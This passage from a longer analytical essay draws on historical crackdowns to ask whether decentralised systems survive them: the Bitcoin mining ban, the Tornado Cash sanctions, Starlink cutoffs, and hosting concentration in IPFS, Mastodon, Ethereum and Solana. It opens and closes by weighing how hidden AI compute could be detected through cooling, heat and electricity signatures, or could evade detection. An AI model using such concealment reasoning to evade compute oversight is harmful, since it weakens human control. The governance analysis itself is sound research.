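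Hiding the equipment is harder than powering it. Cottier and Bye estimated the power capacity of the Horinger campus from commercial satellite images, without access to the site. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Nearly identical buildings elsewhere on the campus had much less cooling, so they probably contained no powerful AI chips. Water vapour above one cooling tower and blurred colours around moving fans showed that some of the equipment was running.

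Those methods would not find a household computer, which produces less heat than a small electric heater. The eight-accelerator server would use more electricity than most homes, but it could go unnoticed in an office or workshop. The small cluster would give off as much heat as nearly 500 portable heaters. Its operators might hide the heat inside a factory or a heated public building, but the electricity meter would still record a heavy load day and night. An opponent with access to the utility's records could search a whole country for that pattern. Operators who generated their own power would need solar panels, turbines or fuel deliveries, which are also difficult to hide.

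## Case histories of attempts to shut down or cut off decentralised systems

In 2021 China's government tried to eliminate Bitcoin mining, an industry whose machines use almost as much electricity as AI accelerators and are about as hard to hide. Within six months the Bitcoin network had nearly recovered, mostly through mining in other countries. Cases like this resemble experiments, because somebody attacks or cuts off a system on a known date and researchers can compare what worked before and after.

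### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central operator. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments to a shared ledger by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new coins. The network's computing power, or hashrate, is the number of guesses all miners make per second, usually given in exahashes, each a billion billion guesses.

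Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, put China's share of bitcoin mining at 75.5 percent in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021, shortly before the government announced its crackdown. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the network's hashrate, or total computing power, fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it was back at 194, almost the level before the crackdown, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

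The network lost about 70 percent of its hashrate, much more than China's measured share. That measurement may have been too low, because Rauchs's data covered only about 37 percent of the network and miners can hide their location. More Chinese machines may also have been running in June, when the rainy season makes hydropower cheap in Sichuan. Analysts infer the hashrate from the number of blocks found each day, which varies by chance, so the lowest daily estimate was probably below the true hashrate.

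The recovery was quick partly because Bitcoin pays out about the same number of coins however many machines compete for them. A miner with computing power h in a network with total power H can expect h/H of the coins. When H fell from 194 to 57, a machine that kept running could expect 3.4 times as many coins once the software had made the guessing easier to suit the lower H. The software makes this adjustment every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes about two weeks. Payments were slow before the adjustment but did not stop.

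*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that these higher rewards should restore the hashrate unless a ban permanently lowers Bitcoin's price, though a shortage of new machines could delay this. In 2021 the machines already existed, and *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes truckloads of them crossing the border from China and Kazakh mining companies receiving large numbers of calls from owners looking for somewhere to plug them in.

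Kazakhstan's share of the hashrate rose from 8 percent in April 2021 to 18 percent in August, then fell to 13 percent by January 2022 after power cuts, higher taxes and a week-long internet shutdown. The United States was a more stable refuge. Its miners' computing power grew from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, or 38 percent of the total.

Some miners never left China. The country's reported hashrate was zero in July and August 2021 and 30 exahashes in September. Cambridge Judge Business School considers it unlikely that miners built so many hidden sites in a month. Many had probably kept running and used foreign VPNs to disguise their location until they felt safer. If China had about 46 percent of the global 194 exahashes before the ban, the 30 that reappeared were about a third of its former capacity.

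Covert mining has continued in China. GulfBase (2025), reposting a Reuters report, says China was back in third place worldwide by October 2025, as miners took advantage of cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some provinces. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) estimates China's share at 14 percent of the network, or about 145 exahashes, but notes that the public data do not show where in China the machines are. This is more computing power than the whole country had before the ban, though it may come from far fewer machines because newer ones are much faster.

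A milder decline in 2026 has lasted longer than the one the ban caused. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that the hashrate was about 12 percent below its peak by late July, after falling for 287 days. There was no new ban, but Bitcoin's price had fallen and mining companies were giving their power capacity to AI data centres, which paid better. A leader could outbid a network for electricity as well as for chips, and moving the network abroad would not help if the leader paid the best prices everywhere.

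### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Ethereum's ledger records payments and can also run programs, called smart contracts. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides who paid whom. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws it to a new address by proving that they know a secret, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. If the pool holds 1,000 unclaimed deposits, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right one. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change or stop the contracts.

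On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from using Tornado Cash, saying it had helped people launder more than $7 billion. The main websites went down. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, but the cryptographer Matthew Green soon posted a copy, and GitHub later restored the original. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, and a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison in 2024. An American jury convicted another, Roman Storm, on one of three charges in 2025.

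Tornado Cash's contracts kept running after the sanctions, but most of its users left. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found that its weekly transactions on Ethereum were on average 72 percent lower between the sanctions and December 2023 than before the sanctions. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, also studied copies of Tornado Cash on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. They report falls of more than 90 percent on all three blockchains within a month, even though BNB Smart Chain and Polygon had weaker ties to the United States. Many users relied on the same wallet software on every blockchain, and the companies behind it had blocked Tornado Cash or added warnings.

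Cristodaro and colleagues use a baseline average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, whereas Brownworth and colleagues use 1,184. The higher figure cannot be an average over the whole period, because Cristodaro and colleagues count only about 202,000 Ethereum deposits in total, which would have taken 53 weeks at that rate. The 72 percent fall is therefore the better guide to typical use.

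They also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ETH and lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before. Deposits minus the withdrawals that Cristodaro and colleagues counted come to about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, so the lasting loss was probably closer to a quarter. But a pool full of old deposits hides its users less well when few others are moving money at the same time.

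### Filters on Ethereum's blocks

The sanctions also put pressure on the companies that process Ethereum's transactions. Every 12 seconds the network picks a participant, the proposer, to add the next block. Specialised builders usually assemble the block and offer to pay the proposer to choose it, and intermediaries called relays pass on these offers. Some relays and builders began leaving out transactions that involved sanctioned addresses.

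The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023) reports that the share of blocks from filtering relays fell from 80 percent in November 2022 to 27 percent the following May, after many proposers switched to relays that did not filter. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that even the relays that promised to comply had all let some sanctioned transactions through.

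Partial filtering does surprisingly little. If a share f of blocks is closed to a transaction, it waits on average 12/(1 − f) seconds for one that is open:

| Share of blocks filtered | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 27% (May 2023) | 16 seconds |
| 80% (November 2022) | 1 minute |
| 89% | 1 minute 49 seconds |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100% | Never included |

A second wave of filtering came in August 2023, when an American court ruled that the sanctions were lawful. Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the large builders they studied went through one company, Titan Builder, which had made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks. Titan was enough to keep waits under two minutes, but if it had also started filtering,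 users would have depended on a few very small builders.

Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) found that the two largest proposers, which together added about 40 percent of blocks, kept accepting sanctioned transactions even though blocks containing them earned 15 to 23 percent less in fees. The researchers conclude that these companies valued openness for its own sake. Brownworth and colleagues note that the sanctions applied largely to Americans and to people and companies in the United States, so some builders and proposers may also have been free to ignore them.

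A rich opponent might use bribes to keep transactions off Ethereum, even though the Treasury could not do so by order. In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026) calculate that a bribe of €0.10 per block, or €720 a day, would keep out a typical transaction. FOCIL, a change to Ethereum scheduled for late 2026, lets a committee force transactions into a block, but Spiesberger and Hartenstein estimate that bribing the whole committee would cost less than €2 per block, or €14,400 a day. Their own design would raise the cost about tenfold. They assume that everyone takes the best offer, which the largest proposers did not do in 2023. Even so, a network that depends on its participants' principles to stay open is vulnerable if an opponent can replace or impersonate those participants.

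In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that OFAC had no authority over contracts that nobody controls, and on 21 March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real rebound in use by 19 June, but that was only three months later, and Storm was still awaiting trial, which gave users another reason to stay away. Still, the sanctions had already kept most users away for more than two years, even though the code kept running.

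### When the owner pulls the plug

A company can cut users off from a system it owns much more easily than China or the Treasury could disrupt systems they did not own. Ukraine's army was exposed to this risk because it depended on SpaceX's Starlink. In September 2022 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022, and that troops lost contact with drones and with one another. SpaceX disputed the report. In early 2023 the company said publicly that it had limited the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

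SpaceX has also used this power in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026 it and the Ukrainian government introduced an allowlist of registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian troops had been using. SpaceX only had to change its own software, whereas Iran's government had to jam Starlink from the ground, district by district. Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army had a comparable satellite service ready to replace Starlink.

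The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected after discussions with the court. Both accounts can be true if one person lost access while the institution did not, though it is unclear who cut Khan off. He moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider, and the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

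A service can be cut off by accident. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's automated system for managing internet addresses disrupted its data centres in Virginia, and Signal stopped working for many of its users for several hours. Signal's encryption prevents Amazon from reading messages, but it cannot keep the service running when the servers that relay them are down. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that only a handful of companies could provide the worldwide infrastructure that the app needs. Service returned the same day because Amazon was as eager to restore it as Signal was, but an owner that had cut Signal off on purpose would not have restored it.

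### Networks that share a few hosts

Signal is centralised, but systems described as decentralised can also end up in the same few data centres. IPFS, for example, is a file-sharing network in which anyone with a copy of a file can supply it. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) found IPFS computers in 2,715 separate networks, but five of those networks held more than half of the computers' internet addresses.

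Estimates of how much of IPFS runs in the cloud differ widely. The 2022 paper put less than 2.3 percent of its computers there, while *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023) found that three hosting companies alone had 51.9 percent. Part of the gap arises because home computers keep changing their addresses, so a survey that counts addresses counts many of them several times and understates the cloud's share. But *The Cloud Strikes Back* still found 39.9 percent of addresses in the cloud when counting that way, so the network must have changed or the two teams must have classified hosts differently.

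The files are also concentrated among a few suppliers. *Studying the workload of a fully decentralized Web3 system* (2022) found that fewer than a tenth of suppliers offered ten or more files, and that several of the largest seemed to belong to one storage service. IPFS could survive the loss of that service, but any file that nobody else had copied would be gone.

Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, is fragile for a similar reason. The servers had different owners and rules, but many of them rented space from the same companies, much as a few stable proxies carried a large share of Snowflake's users. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) simulated the loss of whole hosting networks and found that removing the five with the most users broke Mastodon into 272 disconnected pieces. It also reported that when the largest hosts were lost, the biggest connected piece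 shrank by 49 percent and kept only 45 percent of the servers and 66 percent of the users.

Ethereum relies on a few operators at several levels. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders assembled more than 80 percent of blocks in 2024 and 2025. Losing both would disrupt Ethereum but not stop it, because proposers can build blocks themselves. The two largest proposers are harder to replace. They add 40 percent of blocks and hold roughly 40 percent of the deposited currency, and Ethereum treats payments as final only when participants holding two-thirds of the deposits agree. If both went offline, payments could not become final until the penalties for absence had shrunk their deposits enough, which would take about two weeks under Ethereum's rules. Amazon and a few other hosts run a large share of Ethereum's computers, so an opponent might not need to attack the proposers.

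In November 2022 the German hosting company Hetzner, whose terms forbid cryptocurrency work, blocked about a thousand computers that helped run the Solana blockchain. These computers held around a fifth of Solana's deposits. Solana needs computers holding two-thirds of deposits to operate, so it kept running, and the operators moved to other hosts. It would have stopped if Hetzner's share had been above a third, or if two or three hosts had acted together.

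### What the survivors had in common

Every system that recovered had somewhere to go that its opponent did not control:

| Case | What the opponent controlled | Where the system continued |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | China's territory and power grid | The United States, Kazakhstan, hidden sites in China |
| Tornado Cash | American companies and citizens | Builders and proposers that did not filter |
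| Khan's email | One provider, under American law | A Swiss provider |
| Solana | One hosting company | Other hosting companies |

Covert miners found refuge inside China itself, probably with the help of local officials or power suppliers who knowingly let them operate. But they still needed foreign buyers for their coins and a worldwide network to mine for. SNET, the Havana network that the state absorbed in 2019, had no part beyond the government's reach, and nothing comparable replaced it.

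How quickly people recovered depended on how much they had to rebuild. Khan could open a new account in minutes, and Solana's operators could rent other servers in days. Miners needed about six months because they had to move heavy machines and find power for them. Tornado Cash was an exception, since its software needed no rebuilding but it had not recovered its users after nearly three years. A group that loses its accelerators is in a position closer to that of the miners, except that it may find nobody willing to host it.

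A foreign base also stops protecting a service when governments cooperate. Liberty Reserve, a digital currency company, operated from Costa Rica partly to avoid American regulators. In May 2013 police in several countries arrested its founder and others, seized its website and quickly shut down the service, which had about a million users. Liberty Reserve was an easier target than Bitcoin because one company ran it.

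### Why the record flatters survivors

None of these opponents tried as hard as it could have. The Treasury never ordered American cloud companies to stop hosting Ethereum nodes, which would have hurt many American investors who had nothing to do with Tornado Cash. China let its companies keep making and exporting mining machines, which helped mining recover and partly undid its own ban. Both governments needed the world economy and seem to have been satisfied with getting most of what they wanted at home.

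The historical record also over-represents survivors. Networks that survive keep publishing data, attract researchers and have founders who give interviews, while networks that die early may leave only a dead website. Suppose opponents attack 100 networks and 20 survive. If historians hear about 90 percent of the survivors and 10 percent of the failures, they will know of 18 survivors and 8 failures, and will conclude that 69 percent survive when the true figure is 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Bitcoin and Ethereum are particularly unrepresentative because they were already worth hundreds of billions of dollars when governments moved against them, and that money paid for trucks, lawyers and new data centres.

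Even a complete record would leave the hardest case untested, because none of these cases involved an opponent that could read every electricity meter in the world and did not rely on inspectors who could be bribed. The closest available guess comes from the miners who stayed in China. If every country had banned mining in 2021 and a third of the machines had kept running in secret, as seems to have happened in China, Bitcoin would have continued at about a third of its former capacity. That estimate is probably too high, since the Chinese miners had customers abroad and were hiding from inspectors who could be bribed or fooled.
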